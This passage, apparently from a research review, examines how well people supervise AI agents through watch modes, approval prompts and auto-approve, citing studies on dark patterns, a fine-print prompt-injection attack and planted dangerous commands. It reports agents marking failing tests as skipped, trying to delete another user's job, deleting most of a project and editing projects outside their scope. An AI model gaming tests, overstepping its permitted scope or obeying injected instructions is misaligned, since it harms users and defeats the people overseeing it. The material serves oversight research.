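Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it failed at least one. Guessing would have given 50%. Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict a deep-learning system that ranked posts by toxicity, but not a simple count of commas, because hardly anyone thought of commas. A complicated mixture of popularity, factual tone and toxicity was not compact. Adding random noise to a ranking by likes broke its alignment, and accuracy was only slightly above 60%.

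Feedback didn't always correct people's wrong theories. More than 50 participants began with a simple theory, such as "newest first", and added another factor when a practice question proved them wrong. They seldom said how the factors combined, so their theories could fit almost any result. The parent might do the same with an agent, starting from "it asks before it pays" and adding "unless it's cheap, or it knows the site". She could then explain everything the agent did but still be unable to predict what it would do next.

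The experiment didn't include agents, but we can apply its three conditions to each of an agent's behaviours. A flat ban on purchases, like the one in Anthropic's Chrome agent, seems to meet all three. Buying things comes easily to mind (available), the ban is one idea (compact), and people mostly agree on what a purchase is (aligned). "It asks before doing anything important" is available and compact, but it isn't aligned if the agent and the user disagree about what is important. This happened to the holidaymaker whose agent chose between one bed and two without asking.

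Other behaviours are hard to learn for different reasons. An agent may pass part of a job to a second agent, and users who don't know that this can happen can't take it into account. Whether an agent pauses may depend on the website, the action, the user's settings and the model's own judgement, which is hard to sum up in a simple rule. So people can probably learn some of an agent's fixed limits, but much of what it does within them will remain hard to predict.

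Agents are also harder to learn about than these feeds. The algorithms in the experiment never changed, and participants saw the correct answer after every practice guess. Popowski and colleagues caution that predicting a system's errors differs from predicting its normal behaviour and often requires some knowledge of how the system works inside.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Usage records show how supervision changes with practice, at least among people who write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

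More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, experienced users are focusing their supervision better. The company argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

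But the same figures could mean that people supervise less. A user who approves actions by hand can object by refusing one, but under auto-approve she has to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if she objected less often overall. The reasons for interrupting don't show whether people supervise more, either. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause and found that in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can interrupt for any of these reasons without having checked whether the agent's actions are safe.

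The length of turns matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical prompt from a novice sets off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. It compares novices and experts at the task, rather than new and long-standing users of the agent. If turns lengthen in the same way as people get used to the agent, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would be a fall from 1 to 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions.

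The comparison may also mix different kinds of people. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting makes newcomers more likely to approve actions by hand.

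Researchers would need to know which turns contained mistakes to choose between the two readings. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake, and that a user interrupts 90 turns. If 60 of her interruptions stop a mistake, she catches 60% of the mistakes and stops about 3% of the harmless turns. If only nine stop a mistake, she catches 9% of the mistakes and stops 9% of the harmless turns, which is no better than interrupting at random. Anthropic's chart would show an interruption rate of 9% in both cases.

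Researchers could get this information by planting known, harmless errors in sessions. They would have to follow the same users from their first session and count refusals as well as interruptions. Turning on auto-approve for a random half of the users would also show whether the setting itself changes how many mistakes people catch.

### The shortcuts developers settle on

Interviews give some idea of what experienced users pay attention to, though they can't show how often those users catch an agent's mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used agents at least weekly, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

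Some of their habits came from failures they had seen. One user learned not to leave an agent entirely to itself, because it forgot earlier technical decisions and made conflicting ones elsewhere in the project. Another found that correcting an agent mid-task didn't get it back on track, and now stops it, rewrites the prompt and starts again.

These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. This counts against the idea that experienced users replace approvals with close monitoring, though 17 people are too few to represent Claude Code's users in general. The researchers suspect that the developers could skip watching because they split their work into small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to review.

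They also took shortcuts when reviewing. Many treated a sensible plan as a sign that the agent had worked sensibly, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd, and when they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

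Each of these shortcuts would miss some of the failures in MANDATE. Departures from the expected course of work, often from a plan the user had agreed to, made up 11.5% of the failures on Reddit. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Skimming an agent's summary won't show that the summary is false. In all these cases, what the developer checks looks fine, so they see no reason to give up the shortcut. The interviews don't show how often this happened, because the researchers asked about habits and didn't inspect the code.

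### What practitioners understand and permit

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of the survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third held both views. Almost half of the interviewees, by contrast, described their understanding as partial or absent. They felt confident about what they could see, such as changed files, but less confident about how an agent made decisions or used their data.

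Respondents set fairly clear limits on what an agent may do. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to allow an action if it only read information. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative control of the computer (56.1%). But an agent can stay within such limits and still do more than its user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too.

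Some survey answers are consistent with better-targeted supervision. Respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at requests they didn't expect (63.6%). But 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which suggests that attention fades. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

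A further 31.8% of respondents said they step back once an agent has proved reliable. This may not be learning, because a short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails at one task in ten will complete five in a row 59% of the time, and a user who misses some of its failures will see apparently perfect runs even more often.

The researchers also warn that people may keep clicking "allow" because they are tired or facing a deadline, rather than because they trust the agent. Software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could therefore be learning from clicks the user made without thinking. All of these answers are self-reports, and people may not notice when their attention has slipped.

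### Knowing the agent and knowing the task

People who have used an agent for months may also know their own work better than new users do, and this could explain some of their success. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had Claude read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce.

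Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' ended in "verified success", meaning that Claude judged the user to have achieved their aim and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Being a programmer mattered less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

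However, the link between expertise and success is partly circular. Claude rated people's expertise by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it. Asking for checks and making corrections are forms of supervision, so the result partly means that people who supervise well get better results. Verified work may also still contain a silent defect, an error that no failed test or error message reveals.

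If knowledge of the task matters as much outside programming, the parent is well placed to supervise an agent buying museum tickets, even on her first attempt. She is less well placed to supervise it choosing her home insurance. Over a hundred sessions she may learn when the agent pauses and how to stop it, but not whether the policy covers a burst pipe, which she may not find out until she makes a claim.

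## What do people notice while watching an agent use a browser?

A parent watching the agent buy her museum tickets sees a split screen. One side has text describing what the agent plans to do and has just done, and the other shows the museum's website changing as the agent scrolls, opens menus and fills in forms. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent both have this layout. It is a kind of watch mode, a display that lets the user follow the agent's actions live and stop it or take over.

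To catch a mistake, a user has to compare the agent's text with the page, and both with what she asked for, while keeping up with the agent. The text might read "Selecting a visit date" while the calendar beside it shows that the date is a Sunday. If she is still reading when the agent moves on to payment, she misses the calendar. If she watches the page instead, she sees each click but has to guess the reason for it.

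Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied 22 people supervising Operator on a split screen. Most moved their attention between the agent's text and the page, though some followed only the text. Eight said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the page changed too fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one of them supposed it had picked the cheapest product. Working out the agent's reasons left them less attention for the page.

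Those are people's own accounts of where they looked. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) used an eye tracker to compare people doing a search-and-rescue task with and without advice from a language model in a chat panel. With the model, people looked less at the task and more at the chat. Novices relied on the chat more heavily, while experts divided their attention more evenly. The advice made people more efficient, but they didn't save significantly more victims. These participants were doing the task themselves, so their eye movements may differ from those of someone supervising an agent. But if a text panel draws novices' eyes in the same way, the parent may read the agent's messages about the calendar instead of looking at the calendar itself.

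Reading the record afterwards removes the need to keep up, but people also missed errors in Magentic-UI's traces, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found.

### Sixteen manipulative websites

Tang and colleagues studied whether supervision protects people from dark patterns, interfaces designed to steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. They chose 16 of these patterns from an existing classification and built a mock website for each, in the style of sites such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. The everyday tasks included buying a product, subscribing to a video creator and posting a comment.

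The researchers recruited 22 participants through social media and word of mouth. The average age was 31, and 21 of the 22 had at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator. The researchers varied the order and didn't mention that the study was about manipulation.

The supervisors watched a recording of Operator doing the task instead of controlling a running agent. This spared them long waits and kept the agent's behaviour the same for everyone. They could pause the video. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. The researchers used transcripts to judge whether each person had avoided the manipulation, with a separate test for each design. For example, a participant had to opt out to count as having avoided a pre-ticked box.

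The table shows the share of people who avoided each design. The last column shows Operator's result on the same websites without supervision, from an earlier phase of the study.

| Manipulative design | People alone | People supervising | Operator unsupervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-selected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
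| Details held back until late in the task | 70.0% | 100% | Avoided |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Bait and switch | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
| Emotional or sensory manipulation | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
| Nagging | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
| Layout that favours one option | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
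| Claims of scarcity or popularity | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
| Added steps, too many choices, false urgency, shaming (four designs) | 100% each | 100% each | Avoided all four |
| Misleading claims about what others do | 100% | 90.9% | Avoided |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |

Tang and colleagues write that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the designs when supervising an agent, but their table shows this for only ten. Everyone avoided four of the designs in both conditions, and people avoided the other two less often when supervising. Tran's university news article about the study, *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, wrongly reports that people fell for the designs more often when supervising.

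Averaged across the 16 designs, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. But the percentages for each design come from only about 10 to 12 people, so the result for any single design is weak evidence. For instance, the drop for claims about what others do amounts to a difference of one person.

### Avoiding more while noticing less

After each task, participants also said whether they had noticed anything manipulative. They said "no" 66% of the time when supervising the agent and 59% of the time when working alone. So they avoided more of the manipulative designs when supervising, but reported noticing them less often.

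People can avoid a trap without seeing it. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. That protected them from whatever was in the terms, even if they didn't know what it was. Otherwise they tended to go along with the agent's choices, although they almost always looked carefully when it asked them to confirm something, such as an order.

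Participants also looked mainly at what the agent had selected or opened, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Four said they looked only at the product it had selected, so they missed manipulative claims about the others. Two more inspected only the tab it had opened. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones".

A narrow view of the website does no harm when the user misses a false "only two left" label on a product nobody is buying, but it matters more when they need to compare products. One participant accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realised the bags might be smaller than the ones they would have picked.

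The numbers alone are weak evidence that supervisors noticed less. With 22 people doing eight tasks in each condition, the gap between 66% and 59% is about 12 answers out of 176, which could easily be chance. The interviews are more convincing, but the recordings may have caused some of the narrowing. Participants couldn't scroll up or open another tab in a video, so some of what they "missed" may never have been on their screens. In a live session the parent could take over and look around, but until she did, her view would be much the same as theirs.

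A larger limitation of the experiment is that all 16 websites contained a manipulative design, so supervisors had no harmless tasks on which to raise a false alarm. Someone who skipped every video would have looked like an excellent supervisor. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from recognising bad situations and how much from being more willing to stop.

### What the supervisor added to Operator

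To find out what the human added in supervised sessions, we have to compare those sessions with Operator working alone. Comparing them with people working alone mixes the human's effect with the agent's, because supervised sessions include both.

Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulative designs on its own. People avoided those 11 designs 90% of the time when working alone and 98% of the time when supervising. Nearly half of the total improvement in the table came from these designs, and that part is probably due to the agent. Operator may not have recognised the manipulation, though. Tang and colleagues found that agents often avoided a trap by accident, because they took the first or cheapest acceptable product and ignored everything else on the page.

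On the other five designs, Operator stopped and asked the user what to do. People working alone had avoided the manipulation in these designs only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for supervisors.

How much the human added depends on how we count those five stops:

- If stopping to ask counts as safe, Operator avoided all 16 designs by itself. Adding a supervisor lowered avoidance from 100% to 85%.
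- If an unsupervised agent would have gone ahead and accepted the manipulation, it would have avoided 11 of 16, or 69%. Adding a supervisor raised avoidance to 85%.

The human therefore contributed somewhere between a loss of about 15 percentage points and a gain of about 16. Neither end is quite realistic. An agent waiting for an answer hasn't finished the task, and somebody has to answer it eventually. But under auto-approve, the agent might never ask. The estimate also assumes that Operator behaved in the recordings as it had in the first phase, for which the table gives only one result per design.

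These avoidance rates also don't separate participants who finished the task safely from those who abandoned it. A participant who skipped the video counted as having avoided the manipulation, even though she didn't get the product or subscription. For example, 80% of supervisors avoided the pre-selected setting, which is probably eight people out of ten. If all eight did so by skipping, supervision led to eight unfinished tasks, two bad outcomes and no safely completed tasks.

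The participants also lost little by skipping, since they didn't need the product and just moved on to the next task. The parent still needs four tickets for Saturday. If she stops the agent, she has to start again or buy them herself, so she may put up with more odd behaviour than the participants did.

### When people do the task themselves

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, a poster presented at a 2025 privacy and security conference, Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that user supervision alone can't guarantee safety. But their evidence comes from people who did tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent. The researchers recruited 39 US adults online and asked each to do six tasks, such as looking up a flight, on altered copies of real websites. Participants used a fictional person's details, and the researchers told them to avoid privacy violations. Six agents, including Operator,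 did the same kinds of tasks separately.

The study takes its title from a "fine-print injection" attack. A long privacy policy popped up before the participant could finish, and a clause buried in it told the reader to visit a malicious website and enter personal information. The policy also gave plausible reasons for collecting the data. Thirty-eight of the 39 participants (97.4%) accepted the policy, and 35 (89.7%) went on to enter inappropriate information.

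People did badly on several of the other attacks too:

| Attack | People who fell for it | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious instruction in a privacy policy | 89.7% | 17.9% |
| Paid membership switched on in advance | 76.9% | 74.4% |
| Form field asking for irrelevant private data | 74.4% | 7.7% |
| Emotional pressure to buy a membership | 69.2% | 0% |
| Link to a phishing site | 38.5% | 0% |
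| Link that repeatedly freezes the page | 10.3% | 0% |

These figures come from the poster. An earlier version of the work gave two human results for the preselected membership, 76.9% in its table and 35.9% in its text. The poster keeps the table and omits the 35.9% figure.

The human figures may still be too high, because the study gave participants little reason to back out. They had to finish each task before starting the next, and the personal details weren't their own. All participants completed every task. People entering their own credit score on an airline's website might hesitate.

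Someone who doesn't read privacy policies for herself probably won't read one while supervising an agent that scrolls past it. But participants in the dark-patterns experiment objected when Operator didn't read the terms, although few people read such terms. They may have expected more care from the agent than from themselves. A supervisor who objects whenever an agent skips the terms could stop the fine-print attack without reading the policy, but she would also stop the agent on every honest website where it skipped them.

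In the dark-patterns experiment, Operator stopped to ask on the only website with a pre-selected setting. In the fine-print study, however, it left a pre-selected paid membership switched on in 29 of 39 attempts. It finished only 16 of those tasks, so in many cases nobody would have bought a membership, but Operator can't be relied on to notice a pre-selected option.

Operator's caution also kept it from finishing many tasks. Depending on the attack, it completed only 26% to 51% of them, often because it stopped at a request for information that the task legitimately required. Users who are asked so many unnecessary questions could also start paying less attention to them.

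### Stepping in during live sessions

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people supervising an agent as it ran. Each person did 20 web tasks with CowPilot, an open-source browser agent that users can pause, take over from and hand control back to. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other ten.

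People took few of the steps themselves, averaging 1.6 of 8.7 in an assigned task and 0.9 of 7 in a task they chose, although the paper's overall totals imply a larger human share. They stepped in for three main reasons.

Users sometimes stepped in after the agent made a visible mistake, such as choosing a location filter before it finished searching for a product, or repeating an action that didn't work. At other times they helped when it struggled with a complicated page, by dealing with a drop-down menu or a test for bots. Some users also stopped it before it made a mistake, because an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

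The remaining interventions concerned preferences. Users stepped in when the agent ignored a limit they had set, such as keeping shoes under $100, but also when it went against a preference they had never mentioned. When the agent was buying toothpaste, for example, people realised they cared about the brand only when they saw it choose another one. Watching can therefore help users notice what they forgot to ask for, as well as what the agent did wrong.

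Participants differed in how they supervised. Guo and colleagues used software to sort them into four groups by how often and how late they stepped in, how much they did, and whether they gave control back:

- *Hands-off* users rarely stepped in.
- *Hands-on* users stepped in often and took turns with the agent.
- *Collaborative* users made brief corrections, usually earlier in the task, and handed control back.
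- *Takeover* users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the job themselves.

The researchers told the software to find four groups, which with 20 participants means only about five people per group, so other users may not fall into the same types. The labels also describe what people did rather than what they noticed. A hands-off user might have watched every step and been satisfied, or might not have been watching.

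The researchers recorded when people intervened, but they didn't plant errors and count how many went uncaught, so the study can't show what share of errors people catch. People mostly intervened on mistakes they could see happening. But an agent accepts a pre-ticked box by doing nothing. No cursor moves towards the box and no new page opens, so there is little to draw the user's eye.

The sessions were also short, averaging just under two minutes for set tasks and about a minute and a half for participants' own tasks. In the experiments Bainbridge described, people could keep their attention on a quiet display for much longer, up to half an hour. Supervising an agent that spends 40 minutes comparing holidays would be much more demanding.

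### What would change with a better agent

The dark-patterns and fine-print experiments used agents and models from 2024 and early 2025, and some results are specific to them. How fast an agent clicks, which traps it avoids and when it stops to ask depend on the model and its developer's choices. An agent that asks less often than Operator would give its supervisor fewer warnings.

*How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* tested agents on 700 web tasks, 100 of them from real websites. Dark patterns steered the agents to the intended bad outcome in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. They tended to work better on larger models and on models that reasoned more before acting. The agents worked without supervisors, so the results indicate how much manipulation there may be to catch, but not how much of it a person would notice.

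The human weaknesses are likely to last longer than the agents', because a new model won't change how people read web pages. In the dark-patterns experiment, several participants working alone scanned pages for anything that "jumps out", and some registered for an account because websites normally ask them to. In *SusBench*, a separate test of people and computer-use agents, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that both were especially susceptible to pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information. People working alone also did badly on these three in the experiment by Tang and colleagues.

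Participants mostly relied on surprise when deciding to stop Operator, and more polished agents might remove that cue. If a later agent scrolls through the terms and explains each choice fluently, supervisors will have fewer reasons to stop it, even if it then accepts the same hidden charge. As agents make fewer obvious mistakes, supervisors could catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same people a clumsy agent and a smooth one with the same hidden errors.

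Such a test would need live sessions in which researchers control the errors. One way is to have a person play the agent. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, 20 participants gave instructions to a researcher operating a browser and reacted to the researcher's normal, faulty and risky behaviour.

Recording where people look would help too, although someone can look at a mistake without recognising it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, combined gaze with task results, recorded interactions, bodily signals and people's own reports. It included visible failures and silent ones, which people could find only if they decided to check. A browser version would need ordinary users, and some websites with nothing wrong so that researchers could also count how often people stop an agent unnecessarily.

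## How often do people stop a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

Approving an agent's actions is easier in one respect than watching it work in a live browser, because the agent waits for an answer. People supervising Operator usually looked carefully when it waited. But a coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly for harmless commands. When Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into those requests, 86.4% of the people it tested approved it.

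### One planted command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment and announces that software will by default approve or block the coding agent's actions in the user's place. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the displayed text, so approving the command did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

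Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command planted in their session, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands planted early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell how well they separated dangerous commands from harmless ones. Users of its coding agent refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their sensitivity (d′) was 0.78, compared with 2.12 for the invented reviewer Ana. On the same assumption, it was 0.24 for commands after the fiftieth prompt. If they instead refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, the same share as for dangerous commands, they did no better than someone refusing at random.

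The testers also weren't working on their own code, and they could reasonably assume that nothing they did in a paid study would cause real damage. A developer whose own files were at risk might read the approval requests more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

It's unclear whether the planted commands were easier or harder to catch than real ones. The researchers changed only the approval prompt, so the agent's earlier messages presumably still described the harmless command, and a tester who followed those messages and skimmed the prompt would have had little warning. But many real dangers are less obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to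 delete it. A prompt to delete a job isn't alarming unless the user notices that the job belongs to someone else.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether one person in seven catches nearly every command of this kind or everybody catches about one in seven. In the first case, an employer could deal with the problem by choosing the right people to supervise risky work, but in the second, no one would be better at it than anyone else. Testing each person with several planted commands would have shown which explanation is right.

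It's also not entirely clear who the testers were. The article's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Professional testers may know less about shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) than people who use them all day.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product that it says lets the agent work longer without interruption. It set out to compare its software with "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a lower standard than a careful user. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier article that the change is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wants independent confirmation of some of the company's other security results, but he readily accepts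 that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour.

### Does attention fade?

Each tester contributed only one answer, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. The fall may reflect habituation, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The catch rate could fall from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's figures, even if no tester became less attentive. Suppose careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hurried ones refuse 5%, throughout the session. If 60% of the testers who meet the command early are careful, the early catch rate is 17%. If only hurried testers get through more than 50 prompts, the late catch rate is 5%.

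After 50 harmless requests in an artificial environment, the testers may also have had some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. To separate these explanations, researchers could give everyone the same number of requests, plant several dangerous commands at random points and see whether each person gets worse at stopping them.

Other evidence makes some real habituation likely. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of its coding agent's launch. A third of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also said they had grown less careful. One interviewee who read each request called it exhausting. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

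In the same survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers refused the planted prompt, far fewer than would be expected if nearly half had read it carefully and understood it. The testers and the practitioners are different groups, so this doesn't prove that the practitioners overstate their care, but it is a reason not to judge what people catch by how carefully they say they read.

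### When people are looking for threats

A browser game provides some evidence of whether people fail to recognise dangerous commands or just aren't looking for them. Players have 60 seconds to approve or deny commands from an imaginary coding agent. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players caught 66.3% of the threats on average, across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

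That is almost five times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the players knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found a fairly high catch rate (59.6%) among people asked about every action, but 7 of the 18 actions overstepped the user's request. Threats and overreach are much rarer than this in ordinary work.

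The differences between kinds of threat are more useful than the average:

| Kind of threat in the game | Example | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the project | Reading saved cloud passwords | 35.0% |

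Players missed only about one in nine of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed more than six in seven commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. A gap this large suggests that the testers' main problem was attention, and that many could probably have recognised a dangerous command if they had been expecting one. The players may have known more about commands, though, since many came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

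Paying attention wasn't enough to catch every threat. Players approved the command "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, more than any other threat. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". Here, the script sent a report to an outside server, and the script's text appeared in the agent's log just above the approval prompt. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out. Under time pressure, many apparently judged the command by its familiar name.

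Players in the game also blocked safe commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time, presumably because it resembles the command that wipes a disk. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while allowing at least 80% of the safe commands. Some of the others caught every threat by blocking every command.

These figures count plays, and one person could have played many times. They also include plays by people who treated the game as a joke. *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, published on scalex.dev, mentions players who sent invented scores straight to the server, including one claim to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. Miss rates rose towards the end of a play, which might be because players were tired or because they could see that time was running out.

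### What a 97% approval rate means

Outside experiments, users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic reported 93% in its two earlier articles. It thinks the high rate is a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Two users with the same approval rate can differ greatly in how many dangerous actions they stop. Suppose each sees 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous actions, and refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97%. One user reads every prompt and refuses all 10 dangerous actions along with 20 harmless ones. The other refuses 30 prompts at random and stops, on average, 0.3 dangerous actions.

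To interpret the rate, we would need to know how many requests deserved refusal. OpenAI has published a rough indication for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 needed review, and an automated reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99%.

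The snapshot can't show whether those decisions were right. If they were, a perfect human reviewer would also have approved 99%, and someone who approved 97% would have been slightly too strict. OpenAI's separate approval figure of 99.1% doesn't show whether the decisions were right either, because the company measured it on requests that users had already approved. If a user had approved something dangerous, approving it again would have counted as a success.

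Anthropic contrasts the 3% of single actions that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject. This is good evidence that its users don't approve everything the agent proposes. For a reviewer, a plan also has advantages over a command. It describes the work in ordinary language, it usually comes before a substantial piece of work, and the user knows better than anyone whether it matches what she wanted.

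However, a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design or remembering another requirement. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changes, careful users would produce these same rejection rates. The parent might reject a plan to visit the museum in the afternoon, then approve a payment for the wrong day.

### Turning the prompts off

Approval rates leave out the actions that users never see because they have told the agent to stop asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's agent had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that runs code in a language such as Python, which permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

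Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that a sizable minority of the company's staff let every command beginning with "python" run without approval. One person had let Codex launch a second copy of itself, with all checks off, without asking first.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) documents some of the consequences, using 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The reports described 158 cases of harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and checked its work.

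User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, so no approval prompt appeared. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. A few reports involved both. The model was a factor in 168 reports, and the software around it, including its filters and sandboxes, was a factor in 218.

Most of the failures in user review happened before the dangerous action came up, when the user decided not to be asked for approval. One person turned off an agent's delete protection so that it could clear out duplicate files. The protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

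The 31 uninformative prompts are a different problem. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever is written in that file. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent asks to build a project that includes a malicious component. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, so even a careful reader couldn't tell from it that the component reads the user's login key.

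We can't estimate from these reports how often people miss dangerous actions, because users have little reason to write about a harmful command they refused. The reports also don't show how many people used automatic approval without trouble. Among cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully reverse. Users noticed 83% of the damage at once, but by then it was too late to refuse the action.

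### Is a prompt worth reading?

Switching off prompts can be a sensible choice if reading them costs more than it saves. For a single prompt, reading pays when

chance of harm × loss × chance of catching it > cost of reading.

The "chance of catching it" is how much more likely a user is to catch a harmful request by reading the prompt than by clicking straight through. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, the harm would cost $500, and reading catches half of the harmful requests. Reading one prompt then saves $0.25 on average, which is the value of 20 seconds to someone whose time is worth $45 an hour, or 1.25 cents a second.

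All the numbers in the next table are illustrative, and all assume the same value of time.

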